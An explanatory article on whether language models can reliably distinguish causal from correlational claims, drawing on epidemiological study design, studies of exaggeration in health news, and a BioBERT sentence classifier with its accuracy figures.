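# Can language models reliably distinguish causal claims from correlational ones in text?

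## What it means to tell a causal claim from a correlational one

A causal claim states that changing one thing would change another, as in "coffee lowers the risk of stroke". A correlational claim, also called associational, states only that two things occur together, as in "coffee drinking is associated with fewer strokes". Only the causal claim gives anyone a reason to drink more coffee. Scientific and medical writing often reports a correlation in causal words, and many people now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read it.

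In an invented study, researchers send one questionnaire to 10,000 people over sixty, asking how much coffee they drink and whether they have ever had a stroke. Of the 5,000 who drink coffee daily, 200 (4%) report a stroke, compared with 300 (6%) of the 5,000 who don't. The researchers conclude that coffee drinking "was associated with fewer strokes". A newspaper runs the headline "Coffee prevents stroke".

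A language model could face three different tasks. Labelling means saying what kind of claim a passage makes, justified or not. For example, the headline is causal and the paper's conclusion is correlational. Warrant judgment means saying whether the evidence described supports a causal claim, which one questionnaire does not. Faithful rewriting means summarizing or paraphrasing a text without making its claims stronger or weaker. Summarizing the paper as "coffee reduces strokes" would fail at this, and so would weakening a sound trial's "reduced" to "may be related to".

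Success at labelling is weak evidence of success at the other two tasks, faithful rewriting and warrant judgment. A model that correctly labels the headline as causal from the verb "prevents" may still accept it as a fair account of the questionnaire. Human annotators also rely on wording and meaning. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Zadrozny, 2025) lists five tests that they apply, including whether a reader can form a "why" question about the effect and whether the sentence can become "X causes Y". None of the five concerns the design of a study. Faithful rewriting and warrant judgment can even conflict. If the paper itself had concluded that coffee prevents stroke, a faithful summary would have to repeat the mistake.

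### Why the questionnaire cannot settle the matter

The invented study is observational because the researchers record who drinks coffee but do not decide who does. The US National Library of Medicine makes the same distinction in its definition of observational studies, which Wang and Yu (2026) use to find such studies in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* The invented study is also cross-sectional, meaning that it measures everything at one point in time. In *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, Nascimento, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues (2026) recommend that design for estimating how common a disease is but consider it generally unsuitable for causal conclusions.

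One problem is reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. People who have had a stroke may give up coffee on a doctor's advice, which leaves fewer people with a history of stroke among coffee drinkers. A cohort study would deal with this by enrolling people who have never had a stroke, recording their coffee drinking and following them for years.

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. If people with healthy habits tend to drink coffee in moderation, their habits could lower their stroke risk while the coffee does nothing. Confounders can also hide a benefit. Coffee drinkers are more likely to smoke than other people, according to the observational studies cited in *Does coffee consumption impact on heaviness of smoking?*. The genetic analysis in *Heavier smoking increases coffee consumption* (Bjørngaard,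 Nordestgaard and colleagues, 2017) suggests that smoking is a cause of coffee drinking. Since smoking raises the risk of stroke, it would make coffee look worse than it is.

Selection is a different problem because it concerns who gets into the data. Only people who are alive and well enough can fill in the questionnaire. If coffee made strokes deadlier, many coffee drinkers who had strokes would be missing from the sample, and coffee would look protective. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues, 2026) defines selection bias in its glossary as bias that arises when entering or staying in a study depends on both the exposure and the outcome.

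A randomized trial would assign coffee by chance, say three cups a day for half the volunteers and none for the rest. Diet, smoking and income would then differ between the groups only by chance, and the follow-up would start before the strokes occurred. Nascimento and colleagues prefer to say that randomization minimizes confounding rather than eliminates it, since a badly run trial can still give misleading results. Trials are also expensive, and researchers may not assign some exposures, such as smoking.

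Observational studies linked moderate coffee drinking to a lower risk of stroke and of several heart conditions. Yuan, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Coffee Consumption and Cardiovascular Diseases*, then used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure. People get their variants before they form any habits, so lifestyle is much less likely to confound the comparison. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no association between twelve variants that predict coffee drinking and any of 15 cardiovascular diseases. They suggested that confounding may explain the earlier findings.

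Yet "coffee does not affect stroke" would also overstate this result. The variants account for about 0.48% of the variation in coffee drinking, so the estimates are imprecise. For bleeding within the brain, one kind of stroke, the odds ratio per 50% increase in coffee was 0.97 in British data, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.50. That range is consistent with either a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. The analysis also looked only for linear effects, so it could have missed a benefit confined to moderate drinkers.

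### When observational evidence supports a causal claim

Mendelian randomization is used to support causal claims, yet it is observational because researchers don't assign the genes. "Observational" therefore cannot simply mean "correlational only", although journals have often treated it that way. In 2024, the instructions for authors at JAMA, a leading medical journal, reserved causal language for randomized trials. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024), the latter JAMA's editor in chief, argued for dropping that rule in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies in Medical Journals*. They argued that randomization makes a causal reading more plausible but is neither sufficient for one nor always necessary. For example, a trial may support no causal conclusion if it loses many of its participants, and a careful observational analysis may support one if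 its assumptions hold.

*Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* sets out the usual assumptions formally. Let A be coffee drinking (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y stroke, X everything the researchers have measured about a person beforehand, and Yᵃ the outcome that person would have if A took the value a. Consistency requires that Y = Yᵃ for everyone whose actual habit is a, which could fail if "coffee" covers drinks with different effects. Exchangeability requires that Yᵃ be independent of A given X: among people alike in age, smoking, diet and so on, drinkers and abstainers would have the same stroke risk if they had the same habit. Positivity requires that every such group have some chance of containing both drinkers and abstainers. If all three hold, then

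P(Yᵃ = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) · P(X = x)

The left side is the stroke rate if everyone had habit a, which nobody can observe. The right side is the stroke rate among people with that habit in each group, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size, and researchers can measure all of this. The effect of coffee is the value for a = 1 minus the value for a = 0.

The weak point is exchangeability, because researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether there is an unmeasured confounder and must rely on background knowledge. Quasi-experiments avoid part of this problem by using variation that is close to random, such as a coffee tax that one region introduces and its neighbour does not, but they require assumptions of their own. In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the trial they would have liked to run and then follow it as closely as existing records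 allow. For coffee, that would mean starting follow-up when people begin drinking it, because years later those it harmed early may have stopped or died.

That timing mattered in research on hormone replacement therapy. Studies that included women already taking the hormones suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease. According to Baumeister and colleagues, randomized trials later disproved this, and so did observational studies restricted to new users. Advocates of target trial emulation concede that it cannot remove unmeasured confounding. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

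Cross-sectional studies can also be useful when an effect appears quickly. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of liquorice, which affects blood pressure within a short time. To study that effect, it is better to ask people what they ate in the past day and measure their blood pressure on the spot than to compare last year's diet with today's reading.

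In *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth (2026) report that a few journals, including The BMJ, now decide on causal wording case by case. They also note that researchers with a causal question often phrase it as one about associations, to be safe. Cautious wording therefore doesn't prove that the evidence is weak.

This makes warrant judgment harder to test than it looks. A model could apply the crude rule that trials show causes and observational studies show correlations. It would be right about the coffee questionnaire but wrong about smoking and lung cancer, where the landmark evidence was observational. If a test's answer key follows the same rule, the test cannot distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that relies on study-design words such as "cohort".

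### How strong a claim is

There are several levels of claim between "associated with" and "prevents". *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) ranks them on a seven-level scale, designed to compare papers with press releases and news. Its examples concern wine and cancer; the ones below use coffee and stroke instead.

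| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| No statement | (the text makes no claim about coffee and stroke) |
| Explicit statement of no relation | "Coffee drinking is not associated with stroke" |
| Correlational | "Drinking coffee is associated with fewer strokes" |
| Ambiguous | "Drinking coffee linked to lower stroke risk" |
| Conditional causal | "Drinking coffee might lower stroke risk" |
| Can cause | "Drinking coffee can lower stroke risk" |
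| Unconditionally causal | "Drinking coffee lowers stroke risk" |

Seven levels are a lot to teach a machine. Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, reduced them to four labels for a collection of sentences from medical abstracts, and later work has often kept their scheme:

- Direct causal: "Coffee lowers the risk of stroke."
- Conditional causal: "Coffee may lower the risk of stroke."
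- Correlational: "Coffee drinkers have a lower risk of stroke."
- No relationship: "Future studies should record what kind of coffee people drink."

A conditional causal claim is a causal claim made less certain by a word or phrase such as "may", "might" or "appears to". The "no relationship" label is for sentences that mention no relationship between variables, such as remarks on a study's limitations. The seven-level scale has a separate level for sentences that deny an effect ("coffee has no effect on stroke"), but none of the four labels is specific to them.

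The boundaries between categories also differ between studies. By 2026, Wang and Yu counted "can" plus a causal verb as causal. They had also merged conditional causal claims into the correlational group, reasoning that general readers often struggle to tell the two apart. "Coffee may lower the risk of stroke" is therefore conditional causal under the 2019 scheme but correlational under the 2026 one, and scores from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

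Experts do not always agree either. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cite. Its raters specialized in causal inference and had clear written criteria, but they still often disagreed, and they found the strength of a causal claim harder to judge than its presence. When people disagree this much, a model's score depends partly on whose answers are treated as correct.

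### Measuring accuracy

Most of the usual measures start with counts for a single label. Let TP be the number of sentences that correctly receive the label, FP the number that incorrectly receive it, FN the number that should receive it but do not, and TN the number of remaining sentences.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
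- Macro-F1 = the sum of the F1 scores of all labels / the number of labels
- Cohen's kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label

Published counts from 2019 show how far these measures can differ. Yu and colleagues trained BioBERT, a language model specialized in biomedical text, to apply the four labels to 3,061 sentences. The model marked 230 sentences as conditional causal, 182 of which had the same human label, and it missed another 31. Precision is 182/230, or 0.79, recall is 182/213, or 0.85, and F1 is 0.82. Specificity is 0.98 because conditional causal sentences are rare, even though the model was wrong about one in five of the sentences it marked.

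Over all four labels, the model had an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro-F1 of 0.88, and the same counts give a kappa of 0.85 between model and human labels. A program that always answered "no relationship", the most common label, would have an accuracy of 0.44 on these sentences, a macro-F1 of 0.15, and a kappa of zero.

### What "reliably" would require

A score like that describes one model's performance on one set of sentences, all from abstracts on five health topics. A reliable model would remain as accurate on unfamiliar text, including text from other fields, press releases, and papers published after its training. A general-purpose model may also have been trained on the test sentences and their labels.

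A model's answers should also stay consistent when the prompt is reworded. "Does this sentence claim that coffee affects stroke?" and "Is this sentence causal or merely correlational?" require the same judgment. If many answers differ between the two, a published score depends partly on which prompt the researchers happened to choose.

The direction of a model's errors also matters, because a model that always errs towards causation makes a whole literature look stronger than it is. Errors in both directions will still mislead individual readers, but they partly offset each other over many papers. BioBERT did well on this measure, placing 31 sentences too high on the scale from correlational to direct causal and 32 too low, excluding confusions with "no relationship".

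Even equal error rates can distort a count. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conclusions are causal and a model has a recall and a specificity of 0.90 each. It will correctly flag 180 of the causal conclusions and wrongly flag 80 of the other 800, for a total of 260, which is 30% too many. If both rates are known, this can be corrected, because the true share equals (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1), which here gives 20%. The correction works only if the two rates still hold on the new text.

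## How people write and read causal claims

Researchers usually score a model by comparing its answers with those of human readers. Long before language models could do this work, people classified claims in papers, press releases and news stories by hand. They found that causal wording often gets stronger as findings pass from papers to the public. Trained readers agreed closely when they followed a list of rules, but much less when they had to say what a sentence implied.

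### From the paper to the news

Sumner and colleagues applied their seven-level scale to 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the original research paper and any news stories that followed (668 in total). Only some of the papers reported observational studies, so the analysis of causal claims covers 182 releases and 261 stories. The coders rated the main claim in the title and first two sentences of each release and story, and the strongest statement in the abstract and discussion of each paper.

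The researchers counted a claim as exaggerated if it ranked higher on the scale than any claim in the paper. If a paper based on one questionnaire already says that coffee prevents stroke, a press release that repeats this counts as accurate. They therefore think their exaggeration rates are probably too low.

By this definition, 33% of the releases exaggerated a causal claim. When a release did so, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The odds of exaggeration (the exaggerated share divided by the remaining share) were 81/19, or about 4.3, in the first group and 18/82, or about 0.2, in the second. The odds ratio is therefore about 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 51. Since 81% is only 4.5 times 18%, it would be wrong to report this as "20 times as likely".

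Two further studies used nearly the same method. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) coded 534 press releases from journals including The Lancet, Nature and The BMJ. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the university study with releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded every item.

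| Source of releases | Releases on observational studies | Exaggerated releases | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 182 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Journals, 2011 | 164 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | 154 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |

The result for causal claims is very stable, but a similar result for health advice is not. In the 2011 university sample, exaggerated advice in a press release was associated with exaggerated advice in the news, but the replication found no significant link. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice explains the difference. For example, if a paper links chocolate to less disease and the press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counts as exaggeration under the coding rules.

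Press releases with exaggerated causal claims were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of exaggerated releases got into the news, compared with 50% of the others. For journal releases the figures were 66% and 49%, and the confidence interval for that difference only just includes zero. In the replication, the two rates were almost equal. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss found more coverage for exaggerated releases, so the question remains open.

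Coding one paper with its press release and news stories took three to four hours, and the journal study alone took about 700 full days of work. This labour is a reason to automate the coding.

### Do press releases cause the exaggeration?

The odds ratios are themselves correlations. A scientist who makes strong claims to the press officer may make the same claims to journalists, and some topics may lead all writers to use causal headlines. Reverse causation is less of a concern because the release normally comes out before the story.

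A randomized trial can control for how boldly scientists describe their own findings. For *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), nine British press offices sent in 312 releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. In the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, which meant "increases" or "can increase" for experiments and "may increase" or "is associated with" for observational studies. In the second, they inserted a sentence on whether the study design could support a causal conclusion. The third group received both changes, and the control group received an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

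The effect was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had intended to adjust the release's wording, compared with 52% otherwise. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, not a significant difference.

However, press offices adopted the researchers' wording in only 35 of the 144 releases in the two groups due for new wording. Of the rest, 55 already matched the evidence, 30 made no causal claim, and press offices rejected the suggestions for 24. A large effect per release could therefore easily look small in the averages.

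Sorting the releases by their final wording gives a much wider gap, with 60% of headlines matching the evidence against 32%. But this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, since press offices that accept cautious wording may differ in other ways from those that don't, so Adams and colleagues describe it as correlational. The trial gives some experimental support for the idea that wording passes from releases into headlines, but it can't establish how strong the effect is. It also found no loss of coverage from more cautious wording.

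Press releases later improved, at least for a while. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the six months after the 2014 paper came out with those from the same months a year earlier. They counted a release as overstated if it said one thing causes or can cause another when the paper, an observational study, had said neither. The rate fell from 28% to 13%. The coders worked from texts with the years removed, so they could not favour the later releases.

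It is unclear whether the 2014 paper caused the fall, which its authors helped measure, because there was no comparison group of press offices that had not heard of the paper. The rate in 2011, under a similar definition, was 19%, so 2014 may have been a bad year. Bratton and colleagues raise this possibility.

Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20% over the same period, but the change was not statistically significant. If releases influence news, overstatement should fall by about this much. Suppose 70% of stories are overstated when the release is, and 15% when it is not. The expected rate in the news is then 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72%, or about 30%, in 2014, and 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87%, or about 22%, in 2015. The sample was too small to detect such a change reliably.

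### Causal wording in the papers themselves

Much of the strong causal language is in the research papers before any press officer sees them. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the 168 observational papers in their sample made causal claims. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health studies shared most online, in which reviewers judged that 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles made causal claims stronger than the evidence supported.

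The largest attempt to rate the wording of medical papers by hand is Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*. They screened 5,507 titles and abstracts from 18 prominent journals and reviewed 1,170 articles that did not report randomized trials, 65 from each journal. For each article, two reviewers independently picked out the sentence linking the exposure to the outcome and rated how strongly it implied causation. A third reviewer then saw both sets of answers and gave the final rating.

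Reviewers rated 14% of the linking sentences as having no causal implication, 34% as weak, 33% as moderate and 19% as strong. Yet "cause" was the main linking word in only nine abstracts. The most common was "associate" in its various forms, at 46%. It was also the most common linking word in the randomized trials reviewed for comparison, so a model cannot infer from "associated with" that a study was observational.

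The independent reviewers often disagreed. They gave the same rating in 35% of cases, differed by one level in 41%, and differed by two or three levels in 24%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.29. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When the reviewers rated words in isolation, 26 out of 47 thought "associate" had at least some causal implication, and they came close to a consensus only on "cause".

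Most of the readers had a background in epidemiology, and all had received an hour of instruction, practice articles and written guidance. A model that matched one reader's judgments exactly 35% of the time would agree with that reader as often as a trained colleague would.

Coders of press releases agreed much more often, with a mean kappa of 0.88 in the 2011 university study and 0.97 in the journal study. The difference in tasks probably explains this. The press-release coders had a protocol that classified phrases in advance, with "linked to" as ambiguous and "might increase" as conditional causal. Haber and colleagues wanted their reviewers' own judgment of what a sentence implied. Their reviewers also chose the sentence themselves, and some of the disagreement may come from choosing different ones. So a model that does well against labels from a strict protocol has learned the protocol,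 but people may still disagree about what the sentences mean.

Recommendations often imply causation more strongly than conclusions do. Suppose an abstract ends with "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes. Doctors should encourage their patients to drink coffee." The advice makes sense only if coffee prevents strokes. Haber and colleagues found recommendations in 400 of the 1,170 abstracts. In 44.5% of those, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the sentence linking exposure to outcome, and in only 15.3% it implied causation less strongly. A model that labels only the conclusion would call the coffee abstract correlational.

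In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) looked for such mismatches within the abstracts of the 60 cohort and other longitudinal studies that The BMJ published in 2018. They classified 29 abstracts (48%) as consistently causal, 19 (32%) as consistently not causal, and 12 (20%) as inconsistent. Nine of the inconsistent abstracts set out to examine an association and ended with a causal finding or a call to act on it. The other three had a causal aim but reported only an association.

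Eleven of the 12 were already inconsistent when the authors submitted them, so editors had not caused the confusion in those cases. In the remaining case, the submitted abstract used the word "impact" for an intervention and the published one used "association", but the statistical methods, which were designed to estimate an effect, stayed the same.

Many of the causal phrases that the reviewers collected, such as "at least as effective and safe as" and "an overlooked risk factor", contain no obviously causal verb. In the full text, 11 of the 19 papers in the "consistently not causal" group used causal methods or discussed matters such as remaining confounding and biological plausibility, which suggested a causal aim that their abstracts had left out.

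Estimates of how common causal language is depend heavily on the counting rule. *Watch your language* (Sargeant, O'Connor and colleagues, 2022) found it in 172 of 200 observational studies of animals, or 86%. A study counted if causal wording about its own question appeared anywhere in the article, even after a qualifier such as "might". Haber and colleagues rated one main sentence per abstract. A model's count is comparable with either study's results only if the model follows the same rule as that study.

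### What readers take from the words

Coders distinguish seven levels, but ordinary readers seem to distinguish about three. In four experiments, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017, *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*) asked people to rate or rank headlines by how far one thing caused the other. Participants put direct statements such as "makes" and "increases" at the top, and "can make" and "can increase" below them. They put "might cause", "linked" and "associated with" in a third group and did not consistently tell them apart.

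In one comparison reported in *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017), 71 online participants rated headlines on a scale up to 100. Headlines such as "Being breastfed makes children behave better" scored 75 or more, while versions with "is linked to" or "is associated with" scored around 50. Science education made no difference. Although style guides rank "may" as stronger than "might" and "could", participants treated the three as interchangeable and rated them no higher than a plain correlation.

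A score of 50 could mean that readers think coffee has a moderate effect or that they are unsure whether it has any. In either case, they did not read "associated with" as leaving causation out.

Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that readers infer a causal direction from statements of association. Participants tended to conclude that Y causes X when told "X is associated with Y", but that X causes Y when told "X is associated with an increased risk of Y". Both wordings are correlational under every labelling scheme. On this pattern, readers would infer from "coffee drinking is associated with stroke" that strokes lead people to drink coffee, and from "coffee drinking is associated with an increased risk of stroke" that coffee drinking causes strokes.

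Causal wording still affects readers. People rated the direct headlines higher, and *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which 1,105 readers often took causally worded abstracts as causal evidence. But replacing "prevents" with "is associated with" affects readers less than authors might hope.

These findings affect how exaggeration should be counted, because a press officer who changes "is associated with" to "might lower" does not mislead readers who see no difference between the two. When the Cardiff University team that ran the press-release studies recounted exaggerations in the 2011 university releases using the readers' categories, the rate fell from 33% to 19%.

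The same grouping gives some support to Wang and Yu's 2026 labelling scheme, which groups "may lower" with correlational claims and "can lower" with causal ones. But it does not show that the 2019 four-label scheme is wrong, because "coffee may lower the risk of stroke" and "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" are logically different, and a scientist checking a literature review may need to know which claim a paper made.

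Experts also react to wording, and not always as cautious writers intend. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) gave 142 psychologists, from doctoral students to professors, descriptions of invented non-experimental studies. Some descriptions used causal language and others used phrases such as "predicts" or "is associated with". Participants rated the design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the wording avoided causal terms. They also considered those studies at least as supportive of policy recommendations, although the policies would work only if the relationship were causal. The researchers recruited volunteers mostly through social media, so the size of the effect may differ among psychologists in general.

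### Should causal words be for trials only?

JAMA's instructions in 2024 reserved even "effect" and "efficacy" for randomized trials. In AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, a manuscript editor describes "constantly having to edit out cause-and-effect language" from other studies. The rule is easy to apply because an editor only needs to know whether the treatment was assigned at random. It also offers some protection to readers who, as Sargeant and colleagues point out, may lack the expertise to understand a paper's caveats.

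There are good reasons for caution. Bratton and colleagues cite a finding that later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, fail to confirm about half the correlations behind causal claims in the media. But this only partly supports the rule, because if coffee drinkers don't have fewer strokes after all, then "coffee is associated with fewer strokes" was also wrong.

The best-known objection to avoiding causal language in observational research comes from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, in his 2018 paper *The C-Word: Scientific Euphemisms Do Not Improve Causal Inference From Observational Data*. He argues that researchers who want to know whether coffee prevents stroke should say so. Otherwise their question becomes ambiguous, and they need contrived wording to avoid naming what they are looking for.

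Confounding is a problem only for causal questions. Someone who only wants to predict strokes can use coffee drinking as a clue, whatever the reason for the link, without removing the influence of smoking. Researchers who adjust for smoking, diet and income and then report an "association" are therefore probably asking about an effect. This practice is common. Among the 390 articles that Haber and colleagues read in full, 69% used some form of the word "confound" and 35% controlled for ten or more variables, but fewer than 4% set out a formal causal model.

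Euphemisms can also protect weak studies from criticism. If a critic says that the coffee study ignored smoking, the authors can reply that they claimed only an association, even though their last paragraph recommended coffee. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues call this a "motte-and-bailey". Authors make an attractive claim that is hard to defend, then retreat to a duller, safer one when someone challenges it. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues don't accuse researchers of doing this on purpose, but their experiment suggests that it works, since psychologists rated the vaguer studies as better designed.

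I find no conflict between Hernán's objection and caution about results.

 Naming the causal question does not establish the answer, and a badly confounded study stays badly confounded however frankly its authors describe their aims.

Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo propose a middle course, in which authors, reviewers and readers would work through six questions, given here with coffee as the example:

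1. What is the causal question? (Would drinking coffee daily, rather than none, prevent strokes in people over sixty?)
2. What quantity would answer it? (The difference in ten-year stroke risk if everyone did one or the other.)
3. What is the study design?
4. What causal assumptions does it need? (For example, that the researchers have measured every important confounder.)
5. How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
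6. Is a causal interpretation tenable?

Authors could then use causal language for their aims, methods and discussion, as long as they keep an "if-then" structure, such as "if the assumptions hold, then coffee lowers the risk of stroke." The proposal does not imply that most observational studies deserve a causal reading. Some that begin with a causal question will end with only an association.

The drawback is that the decision becomes a matter of judgment. Competent reviewers can disagree about whether a confounder is missing, but they will rarely disagree about whether a study was randomized. Journals would also need enough reviewers who know the methods. More recent guidance is broadly similar. Feeney and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Labrecque and Kezios ask researchers to state explicitly whether their question is causal.

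### What counts as a model's mistake

A model's output can be right under one of these standards and wrong under another. Every paper in the invented examples below reports a cohort study.

| Paper | Model's summary | Seven-level scale | Readers' three categories | Causal words for trials only | Explicit assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes" | "Coffee may lower the risk of stroke" | Exaggerated | No real change | Wrong | Depends on the paper's question and assumptions |
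| "Assuming no unmeasured confounding, coffee lowered the risk of stroke" | "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes" | Weakened | Weakened | Right | Wrong: the causal question and the assumption are gone |
| "Coffee lowers the risk of stroke" | "Coffee lowers the risk of stroke" | Faithful | Faithful | Wrong | Wrong unless the paper defends its assumptions |

The scale and the readers' categories compare the summary with the paper, so they test whether the summary is faithful. The trials-only rule and the requirement for explicit assumptions compare the claim with the evidence, so they test whether the evidence warrants the claim. In the case in the last row, a benchmark that mixes the two tests would penalize a model for copying its source correctly.

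The trials-only rule makes an answer key easy to produce, because the grader only has to find the study design and check the verb. The 2019 press-release trial used this kind of key to define which claims matched the evidence. That was reasonable for giving press officers quick advice, but it would be too crude for testing a model's judgment.

A test based on explicit assumptions is better but takes more work. The answer is often missing from the abstract, as in the 11 BMJ papers whose full text suggested a causal aim that the abstract did not mention. A subject expert has to read the methods and judge whether the assumptions are plausible, and experts may disagree. One option is to keep all their answers, so that a model isn't penalized for an answer that some of the experts share.

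If-then claims also don't fit well under any of the four labels. "If we have measured every important confounder, coffee lowers the risk of stroke" contains a direct causal verb and no "may" or "might", so a classifier could easily label it direct causal. A summary that drops the condition overstates the paper's claim, but a check that compares only the verbs would miss the overstatement.

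## Classifiers trained on labelled sentences, and the counts made with them

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples for one labelling task. It can label tens of thousands of abstracts, far too many to code by hand. Researchers have used such classifiers to estimate how many observational studies end with a causal claim and which authors make such claims most often.

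### How the 2019 classifier was built

The 3,061 sentences that Yu and colleagues labelled in 2019 come from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. The researchers used only abstracts with a separate conclusion section, where authors usually state their main finding. They varied the sample in three ways:

- Topic: nutrition, diabetes, obesity, breast cancer and cholesterol.
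- Study design: randomized trials and four kinds of observational study. These were cross-sectional studies, case-control studies (which compare people who have a disease with people who don't), and cohort studies that either followed people forward or looked back through records.
- Length: conclusions of one, two, three or four sentences. The researchers dropped longer ones because formatting errors in the database sometimes ran the next section of the paper into the conclusion.

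Two annotators then labelled every sentence in 30 of the conclusions and highlighted the words they had based each label on. Their kappa was 0.98. One of them, who had a background in linguistics, labelled all the other sentences alone and took doubtful cases to the team. This produced 3,126 labelled sentences. The researchers excluded 65 that expressed more than one kind of relation, and trained and tested their models on the other 3,061.

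That kappa was calculated from at most 120 sentences. Like the coders of press releases, the annotators had a guide that listed typical words for each label, such as "associated with" and "predictor" for correlational claims and "lead to" and "reduce" for direct causal claims. Leaving out the 65 mixed sentences made the test slightly easier than labelling real abstracts, where a sentence like "coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes and lowered blood pressure" needs two labels.

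The next step was to train a model on the labels. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to predict hidden words in large amounts of text. BioBERT is BERT with further training on biomedical text. To fine-tune such a model, researchers add a final layer that turns its internal representation of a sentence into a probability for each label. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the human-chosen label for each sentence more probable. Only 7% of the sentences were conditional causal, so a model that never predicted that label would have incurred little penalty. Yu and colleagues therefore raised the penalty for mistakes on rare labels.

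Each model was tested by five-fold cross-validation. The sentences were divided into five parts with the same mix of labels, and the model was trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. This was repeated until each part had been the test set once, so no sentence was labelled by a model that had trained on it.

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Single words and pairs of neighbouring words | 0.772 | 0.722 |
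| Recurrent neural network | Word meanings, read in both directions | 0.836 | 0.811 |
| BERT | Each word in the context of the whole sentence | 0.889 | 0.874 |
| BioBERT | The same, with further training on biomedical text | 0.901 | 0.881 |

The linear model uses almost no grammatical information, so its score suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to classify many sentences correctly. Using context raises the score a great deal, but the extra biomedical training adds less than 0.01. More labelled sentences of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since BioBERT's accuracy levelled off at about 1,500 training sentences.

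### Where it goes wrong

The table below shows how BioBERT labelled the sentences. Each row is a human label and each column is the model's answer.

| Human label | Correlational | Conditional causal | Direct causal | No relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | 922 | 11 | 11 | 54 |
| Conditional causal | 5 | 182 | 9 | 17 |
| Direct causal | 13 | 14 | 424 | 43 |
| No relationship | 65 | 23 | 39 | 1,229 |

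BioBERT confused correlational and direct causal claims in only 24 of 1,492 sentences (1.6%). Of its 304 errors, 241 involved the "no relationship" label, so the harder problem for this model was identifying whether a sentence reported a finding at all.

Yu and colleagues trace many of these errors to causal words in sentences that report no finding. Examples include a description of nurses' training in aromatherapy massage as "critical to achieving positive results" and a question about why children's nutrition has not improved although their families' living conditions have. Causal words in subordinate clauses also led to errors, as in a sentence about studies "that have assessed the impact of monitoring guidelines". The model also made errors on less common causal expressions, especially nouns, such as "the key role of" exercise in children's health.

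Some of these errors are debatable. Many readers would read the remark about nurses' training as a causal claim, but the guide limited the causal labels to relationships between a study's variables.

### Why precision falls when causal sentences are rare

When BioBERT labelled a sentence direct causal, it was right 88% of the time. That figure holds only for text in which direct causal sentences are about as common as in the corpus, where they make up 16%. Recall and specificity depend less on that share, because each is measured on only one kind of sentence. BioBERT identified 424 of the 494 direct causal sentences, a recall of 0.858. It wrongly labelled 59 of the other 2,567 sentences direct causal, a specificity of 0.977.

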